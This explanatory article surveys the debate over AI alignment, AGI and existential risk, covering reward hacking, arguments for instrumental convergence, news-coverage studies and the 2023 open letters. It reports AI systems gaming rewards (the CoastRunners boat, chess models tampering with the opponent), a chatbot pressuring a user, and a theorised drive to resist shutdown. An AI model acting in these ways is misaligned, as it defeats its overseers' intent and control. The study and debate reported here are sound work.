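# The debate over whether AI alignment and artificial general intelligence deserve mainstream attention

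## Alignment, AGI and the argument before ChatGPT

The debate over AI alignment is about whether people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence, and how much attention newspapers, governments and researchers should give that possibility. A few mathematicians raised the worry in the 1950s and 1960s, but for decades hardly anyone outside computer science took it up. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone, in November 2022, and changed further in 2023, when researchers and executives warned of the danger in open letters.

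Much of the debate is between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. The safety community works mainly on accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. The ethics community works mainly on the present harms of AI systems, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs, and on who holds power over the technology. Both groups, and the sceptics who belong to neither, had developed most of their arguments before ChatGPT existed.

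### What alignment means

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and the word also covers research on how to do so. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, describes a simple example of failure in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. OpenAI had trained a program to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a higher score. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race, preferably first, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect progress in the race.

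The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish.

The program had worked as specified, because its stated goal was a high score and it got one. Researchers call this reward hacking. Clark and Amodei thought it would recur because people can rarely write down exactly what they want and so use something easy to measure instead. The two suggested remedies, such as having the program imitate human players or letting people rate its performance, but warned that these might have faults too.

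Reward hacking persists in newer models. Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about AI catastrophe. The review found that more capable models game their measures in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence on whether they do it more often is mixed. Some cases are merely odd. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins because a scoring system OpenAI had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher marks to text with such creatures in it.

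Goblins are harmless, but the argument about existential risk concerns the same kind of mismatch in a system that can act in the world more effectively than people can.

### How much depends on the definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but published definitions differ. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) compares his definition with several others and criticises it for leaving out physical skills. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a well-educated adult as the standard.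 Their definition leaves out physical skill and specialised job knowledge, so a system could meet it and still fail OpenAI's.

Hendrycks and colleagues also turned their definition into a score. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Under these weights, a machine that outdid every living mathematician would get the same ten points as one that had mastered calculus. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted should count as AGI.

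In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, depended on the software around the model. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

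Others put the date years earlier. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published the same month, reports that the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, says today's systems do not qualify, since a truly intelligent one would not have to read the entire Internet first. The two men disagree about much the same machines, so a forecast that AGI is ten years off, or a survey in which half the experts expect it by some date, means little without the definition used. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new principles put less emphasis on AGI and more on power and present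 problems.

Superintelligence is a higher level of capability than AGI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

### The argument for existential risk

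Most versions of the argument draw on papers by Bostrom and by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Put as simply as possible, it runs:

1. People can, in principle, build machines far more capable than themselves.
2. Great intelligence does not bring good goals with it. A very capable system could have almost any goal.
3. Designers find it hard to give a system exactly the goal they have in mind, as with the boat.
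4. Very different goals make the same sub-goals useful, such as staying switched on, keeping the present goal and gathering resources. This is instrumental convergence.
5. So a system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, and if it were much more capable than its overseers it might succeed.
6. People might then lose control for good, or die out.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the second step the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and he argues that this skill can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a particular island. He argues that a machine could be a superb planner and still lack the ability to grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and would move any fully rational agent. This answers the possible objection that a sufficiently intelligent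 being would work out what is right and then do it. The thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and does not predict which ones engineers will produce.

The standard illustration of the fourth step is a chess robot. Omohundro (2008) argued that even this harmless-sounding machine, unless its builders took special precautions, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other computers and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He later summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), which says that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. This reasoning doesn't require the robot to fear death, which is why Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives". He points out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns but mostly do it, because trouble with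 the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He thinks a machine has even more reason to keep its goal than to survive, because software can copy itself, but a copy with a different goal wouldn't serve the original one. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals to become a partner others could trust.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects to the robot example. It argues that a chess program searches through chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. The off switch is not a chess move, so more computing power will never lead the program to it. This seems right about chess engines, but it is much less reassuring about systems that can take any action a computer allows, and the post itself raises the case of a wider search space. In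 2025 Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against a stronger opponent, and some tried to tamper with the game system instead, for example by modifying or deleting the opponent.

Some later steps in the argument are weaker. In 2012, Bostrom claimed that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these sub-goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) went much further, claiming that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", a line the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in order to test it. The second claim follows from the first only if the goals are wrong enough to matter, the errors do not show up while the system is still weak enough to correct, and no other safeguard holds. Much of the later dispute is about these extra assumptions.

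### The debate from 2014 to 2022

*Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership, and the argument gained famous supporters the same year. In an article for The Independent on 1 May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited a new Hollywood film about AI and complained that hardly anyone was preparing for such technology in real life. They compared this to hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and merely promising to leave the lights on. They named only four institutes, all non-profit, that did serious research on the problem.

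In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 8,000 people signed it, including Hawking, Bostrom, Elon Musk, Hassabis and three pioneers of modern AI who would later disagree sharply about the danger, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The letter drew such a broad group because it was mild. It called for AI systems that "must do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction; only the attached research agenda discussed loss of control. A signature therefore shows little more than that the signer thought safety research worthwhile.

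Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought even that was premature. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he was still using the comparison a year later. Ng saw no realistic path from existing software to a dangerous machine. He thought such a machine might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how anyone could work productively on the problem so far in advance. He also thought the worry did harm. In an answer on Quora, he wrote that leaders were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom", and by 2017, according to Stanford's business school, he was saying that hype about evil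 AI served to whitewash the more serious problem of lost jobs.

Some of these claims have held up better than others. His guess that AGI was centuries away looks poor now that the president of OpenAI says it is here by any definition. His claim that nobody could do useful work on the problem soon became doubtful, because the boat in the lagoon, a small but real case of it, dates from the year after the interview. He was early to worry about jobs, and many people now share that concern.

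Both sides also claimed that experts agreed with them. In 2015 a blog post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, answered a list of sceptical researchers with a list of worried ones, and argued that the two lists made the field look more divided than it was. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a one-question survey, which the main American society for AI research sent to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. It asked when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni counted anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that September he published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did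 not see superintelligence as a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They added that Etzioni could have used the same figures to announce that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the most-cited AI researchers about consequences, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

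Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, though Dafoe was not neutral, because the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, listed him as a research associate. Their own figure also needs care because it combines people who expected a moderately bad outcome with people who feared catastrophe. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by the rest. The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Etzioni had told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but he denied that it was urgent.

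Meanwhile a different criticism was growing inside the technology companies. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues. The paper was about the race to build ever larger language models. They argued that the models used a great deal of energy, which harmed people who would gain little from them, and absorbed racist and sexist material from training text too vast for anyone to check. The title refers to their claim that the models strung likely words together without grasping their meaning, so that readers would mistake fluency for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names. She set conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. That December Google announced that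 it had accepted her resignation; Gebru says the company fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest.

The affair gave the AI ethics community a public cause, and the paper gave it a view of AI quite unlike Bostrom's. In this view, the trouble came from companies overselling a limited product, a "parrot" that was not going to seize control. That view has become harder to hold now that Astra scores 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to figures collected by AGI Society. But the complaints about bias, energy and corporate power do not depend on it, because a very capable system can still be unfair.

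### Four questions

People who ask whether alignment and AGI deserve attention are usually asking several questions at once, and answering one need not settle the others. Etzioni accepted that the danger was possible but denied that it was close. Russell also thought it was a long way off, but wanted work on it to start anyway.

- Is the danger real? This turns on the numbered argument above, and on whether actual systems behave as it predicts.
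- How near is it? Here the definitions of AGI and superintelligence do much of the work, along with forecasts.
- Can anything useful be done now? Ng thought not. If he was wrong, even a distant danger could justify some research today.
- What does the attention cost? Money and political time spent on extinction might otherwise go to jobs or biased software, unless concern about one problem also raises concern about the others.

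## News coverage of AI before and after the launch of ChatGPT

In the year before ChatGPT, the leading American newspapers mostly wrote about AI as a technology already in use, with ordinary benefits and faults. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, in *Disappointment or hype?*. They found that the tone was cautious and that the articles focused more on current effects than on speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only the developers or sellers of an AI tool talked about it. The three newspapers' coverage of AI had peaked in 2019 and then fallen.

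Two of the best-known AI stories of the following months were about chatbots that seemed to have feelings. In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed its unreleased chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient. Lemoine published conversations in which LaMDA produced sentences about a fear of being turned off. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, and fired him in July.

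In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine Bing. Kevin Roose of The New York Times typed to it for two hours, and it generated messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* includes the resulting headline, which contained the line "I Want to Be Alive", among its examples of hyperbole. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

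Neither story was quite about alignment. Lemoine claimed that a chatbot had feelings, which the argument for existential risk does not require. The Sydney story came closer, because Microsoft wanted a search assistant and got something it clearly had not intended, though the chatbot could only produce text.

### Counting a year of articles

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of coverage before and after the launch. It covers the six months on either side of 30 November 2022. Most earlier research had relied on prestigious newspapers, so this study started from a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and excluded those that required a subscription. The sample was 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the remaining 18 sites, which included the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of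 India.

They studied the content using frame analysis, in which a frame is a type of situation with roles to fill. In one of their examples, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" indicates a frame named Warning. The artists fill the role of speaker, and the use of AI-generated images fills the role of topic. A program labelled 420,155 frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. These labels record more than a count of gloomy words would, because they can distinguish doctors warning about an AI system from an AI system warning doctors about a tumour.

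The researchers then picked out the frames connected with danger, such as risk, weapons, theft and deception. Two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a remedy for it or neither. Where the table gives two figures, each is one reader's result.

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a month | 132 | 842 |
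| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source | 35% / 31% | 64% / 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a vague threat from AI | 13% / 16% | 28% / 30.5% |
| Articles mentioning AGI | 15 | 100 |

The number of articles rose a little more than sixfold. The rise is given as "tenfold" in the paper's abstract, which roughly fits the five Indian sites but does not match these figures. Even sixfold may be too high, since the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

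The rise in articles with a danger frame may also overstate the change, because the later articles mentioned AI about a third more often and so had more chances to include such a frame. Danger frames as a share of all frames are a fairer measure. That share grew by about a quarter, and the Warning frame's share tripled.

The share of sentences about danger that presented AI as the source rose from about a third before the launch to about two thirds afterwards, which was the biggest change. Much of this increase concerned particular uses, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams. Vague threats that didn't explain what AI might do or to whom roughly doubled.

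Only about 1.9 percent of articles mentioned AGI, both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, so a worrying article from early 2023 was more likely to be about a scam than about superintelligence. But because there were so many more articles after the launch, a daily news reader would have come across AGI nearly seven times as often as before.

The same goes for language that treats AI as a person. The number of sentences in which AI thinks or speaks rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share of the total fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent, even with Sydney in the news. The share fell partly because the earlier months had many items about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70.

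Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes in wording. The second period also included the first open letter, in March 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May, so warnings would probably have increased even if ChatGPT had raised no concern.

### Who gets quoted

After ChatGPT's launch, the share of frames about leaders, mostly company executives and politicians, rose by about 70 percent. The share of frames for statements also rose, which suggests that reporters were quoting people more. The researchers did not check who those people were, but they suspect that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, made an older problem worse.

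Reporters have long relied on a small number of experts, many of them from industry. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019) examined American and British news and, in Ryazanov and colleagues' summary, found that ten scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. Women made up only 6 percent of the sample. The study covered only the most prominent AI scholars on Google Scholar, so the 70 percent figure shows how unevenly coverage is distributed among academics who are already famous. Others may get even less attention. The reporting is also concentrated, with one journalist, Cade Metz, writing more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four outlets over 11 years.

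Chief executives have since become the main commentators. They made up almost half of the commentators in coverage from the first half of 2026, according to *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-measurement firm CARMA. They also generated the most positive coverage, yet people surveyed in 19 countries ranked them among the least trusted sources on AI and trusted academics most. Because so few people comment regularly, one famous researcher who changes his mind can probably affect the news more than a survey of hundreds of his colleagues.

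### Different countries, different risks

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared news articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the harms reported in each article and sort them into seven categories. The model agreed closely with human readers on a test sample. For four of the categories, the table gives the share of each country's articles that reported a harm of that kind. An article could report harms in several categories.

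| | Economic, social and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

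Articles in the same category can cover very different problems. Among American outlets, those on the right reported discrimination and toxic content most often, in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent for those on the left. But outlets on the right complained that chatbots favoured leftists, while those on the left reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. In the category for failures of AI systems, outlets on the left wrote about chatbots with crude safeguards, and those on the right wrote about machines that might wipe out humanity.

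*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), an earlier version of the research that covered 27 countries, gave extinction its own category. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 7.24 percent mentioned existential risk, while about half reported harms to society such as lost jobs or political deception. Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk more often than those on the left (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent). Existential risk came up in about 3 percent of all 42,853 articles collected, many of which reported no harm. These figures are rougher than those in the six-country study, because the model's sorting matched human judgement much less well.

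American and Canadian news is also more negative about AI than news elsewhere, but much of this reflects how negative North American news is in general. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the moral of articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, up to September 2024. North American morals more often concerned risk, greed or bias, and less often progress or cooperation. Based on the models' ratings, a North American article about AI had a 33.1 percent chance of being negative, more than double the figure in any other region. The chance was higher still, at 40.8 percent, for North American articles on other subjects.

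After Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5 percentage points. Their comparison with other news is more convincing than this adjustment, which may go too far. An article can be negative because its subject is a danger from AI, so correcting for tone removes some of the concern the researchers wanted to measure.

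*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that Chinese state-aligned media almost never discussed the risks of AI and often expressed national pride. The lack of risk coverage may reflect editorial control more than what Chinese readers or researchers think.

### Four competing narratives

Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three colleagues offered a way to sort the arguments themselves in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (2024). As Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from a co-author's university, explains, they identified four narratives:

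- Future AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly extinction.
- AI could solve global problems, its risks are minimal, and developers should speed up. Supporters call this effective accelerationism.
- The real risks are already here, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access, and deserve priority over speculation.
- Governments should deal with present and existential risks together.

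The first and third narratives largely match the positions of the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Gilardi and colleagues suspect that each narrative may serve commercial or political interests, and that a dominant one can distort research and policy. They also found that 46 percent of news articles about generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) were negative. That figure cannot show which narrative was dominant, since articles about deepfakes and about extinction would both count as negative.

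In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found three recurring disputes in 371,312 newspaper articles, posts on Twitter and 57 interviews with AI professionals. The disputes were over whether people design AI or its abilities emerge from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. People can combine positions on these in many ways, so the four narratives are probably best treated as common sets of views.

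Critics disagree about whether press coverage of AI is too alarmist or too uncritical. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports technologists' complaints about a relentless focus on "killer robots" and cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls an "AI panic". As its title suggests, the article also criticizes uncritical reporting.

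João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023 and rejected the idea that journalists had simply hyped AI. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães objects that journalists presented AI as inevitable, which suited the big technology companies, and gave too little space to people who wanted to resist it. Both complaints can be right, because an article can warn of disaster and still treat the technology as unstoppable.

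### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

AI is now a routine subject in the news. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language news sources and found that about 10 percent of stories published between January 2025 and June 2026 mentioned AI, while about 2 percent mentioned climate change. The search counted passing mentions, so it measures how common each subject is rather than how much reporters wrote about it.

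For much of this period, the tone was fairly positive. The European Commission's research service (JRC, 2025) described mainstream coverage of generative AI as predominantly positive and found more alarm in unverified sources. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) rated 47 percent of 498 Danish articles as positive, though the articles were about AI in companies, where good news may be easiest to find.

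In Sanchis's analysis of 6,006 articles from 500 outlets around the world, the share of optimistic articles fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in the first half of 2026. Even as optimism declined, attention moved from the loss of human oversight, the dominant risk in 2025, to more immediate threats such as cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

These counts end in June 2026, before that summer's incidents with AI agents and the warnings from AI companies' own employees. The evidence on later coverage is mainly journalists' impressions. A Los Angeles Times columnist who rejects the warnings complained in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that almost every news site and cable show had taken up the extinction story. Linehan (2026) thought the coverage gave readers too few answers, writing in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*,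 a media column in The Irish Times. Both may be right, but two columns are weak evidence of how much coverage the subject received.

### Did the coverage change what people think?

Counting words in articles cannot show whether coverage shapes public attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that European surveys link differences in coverage to differences in public attitudes, but newspapers may reflect their readers' views as much as they influence them. Vicsek and colleagues point out that audiences rarely just adopt the view presented to them, because their education, values and experience also affect what they think. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media fueled moral technology panic*, say that the relationship between media panic and audience panic remains unclear.

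Public trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 percent while the coverage that Sanchis measured became less optimistic, the opposite of what we would expect if headlines determined opinion. Sanchis suggests that people were judging AI by using it at work and at home. That is plausible, but the data cannot rule out that trust would have risen further with more favorable headlines.

An experiment can separate the two by showing different headlines to randomly chosen groups and then asking about their concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. But reading a few headlines in a survey is quite different from living through months of AI news.

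## The two open letters of 2023

Researchers and technology executives published two warnings about AI in the spring of 2023. In March, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In May, a one-sentence statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Different organisations wrote the two, and some of the best-known people who signed the second had refused to sign the first.

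### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, but it became widely known only on 28 and 29 March. The institute had also organised the mild open letter of 2015, but this one made a specific demand, that all laboratories stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write common safety rules, checked by independent auditors, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

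"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, build minds that might one day outnumber and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the last two questions concern existential risk. The letter also called for watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, new regulators and public money for safety research, so a reader who cared mostly about fake news or unemployment could find something to support.

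"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also supported its call for a pause by quoting a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter calling for a pause did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would check that a laboratory had stopped. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested measuring power by the computation used to train a model and pausing above some threshold, but it named no figure. It also responded to fears that other countries would catch up, arguing that six months was too short for that. As a precedent, it cited biologists' decision to halt some recombinant DNA experiments until a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on rules. That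 example shows researchers can stop voluntarily, but the biologists were not competing to sell a product to millions of people.

### Real and false signatures

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported on it in Fortune. Aguirre (2024) writes in *The Pause Letter* that the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May and eventually more than 30,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three research scientists at DeepMind also signed, but Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that nobody from OpenAI had.

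Some of the most striking names were false. Vice found that people had signed as OpenAI head Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Altman's name made it look as if he wanted his own company to stop. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* added Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule to the list of false names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute confirmed to the site that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake.

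The institute blamed the false signatures on an early social media leak, which let pranksters add names before it was ready. It then stopped displaying new signatures until staff had checked them. By 31 March it could say that the names at the top of the list were genuine, but this gave less assurance about the thousands further down. The false names probably harmed the letter's reputation more than its substance, since Bengio, Russell and Musk really had signed.

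### Why people signed

Even a genuine signature doesn't show what the person agreed with. The institute's staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people at length.

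Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted anyone who signed had expected one, and did not even want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

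They signed anyway to draw attention to their concerns. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped to give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since any firm that slowed down alone would fall behind. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few who worried mainly about extinction. He argued that even a 1 percent chance of it was reason enough not to build such systems.

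Most of the others talked about more immediate problems. Vardi expected better phishing emails, and Winfield was angry about the treatment of people in poor countries who screen violent content for technology companies. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was most worried about weapons. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, objected that an engineer who invents a new kind of bridge does not just build one and let the public try it. He also worried about badly specified objectives, like the score in the boat race.

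Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is small and biased. About three quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and the researchers had sought out early signatories with public email addresses and people linked to their own university. Their results can't be used to estimate what share of the 30,000 signatories feared extinction. But a few cases like Vardi's are enough to show that signing the letter did not always mean agreeing with it. These signatories had not misread the letter, since its list of questions began with propaganda and jobs. They disagreed with its drafters mainly about the remedy and how much weight to give the last question.

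### Criticism from both sides

The drafters had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as evidence for the "profound risks" of AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their coauthors objected within days. In a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they accepted some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI development. But they rejected the premise that companies were building "powerful digital minds".

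They argued that this language led people to trust the output of chatbots too much and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. If a "mind" causes harm, a reader may forget that a firm chose to build and sell it. They also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to AI, arguing that the race to build larger models was a series of business decisions that laws could change. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

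DAIR overstated its case when it said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter's drafters mentioned propaganda and called for liability, though they wrote nothing about exploited workers or the taking of data. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, made a narrower criticism in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so set priorities that suited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, among them the Musk Foundation, a major donor. The institute replied that it cared about present harms too and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive". Researchers later tested whether one concern draws attention from the other.

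Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, had the opposite complaint. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected the signatories and that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He was concerned with what would happen once machines became smarter than people, and he feared that solving alignment could take decades, in which case a six-month pause would achieve very little.

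Yudkowsky wanted to "shut it all down". He thought that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. This extraordinary demand makes sense only if one is nearly certain that continuing would be fatal. Nate Soares, the executive director of Yudkowsky's own institute, still signed the pause letter. Its drafters also thought six months was too short. They expected their wider proposals to take longer and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for them.

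### Hinton leaves Google

The next warning came from Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google since 2013 and left in early May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he was then the most cited researcher in computer and cognitive science and had trained many of the people who led the field.

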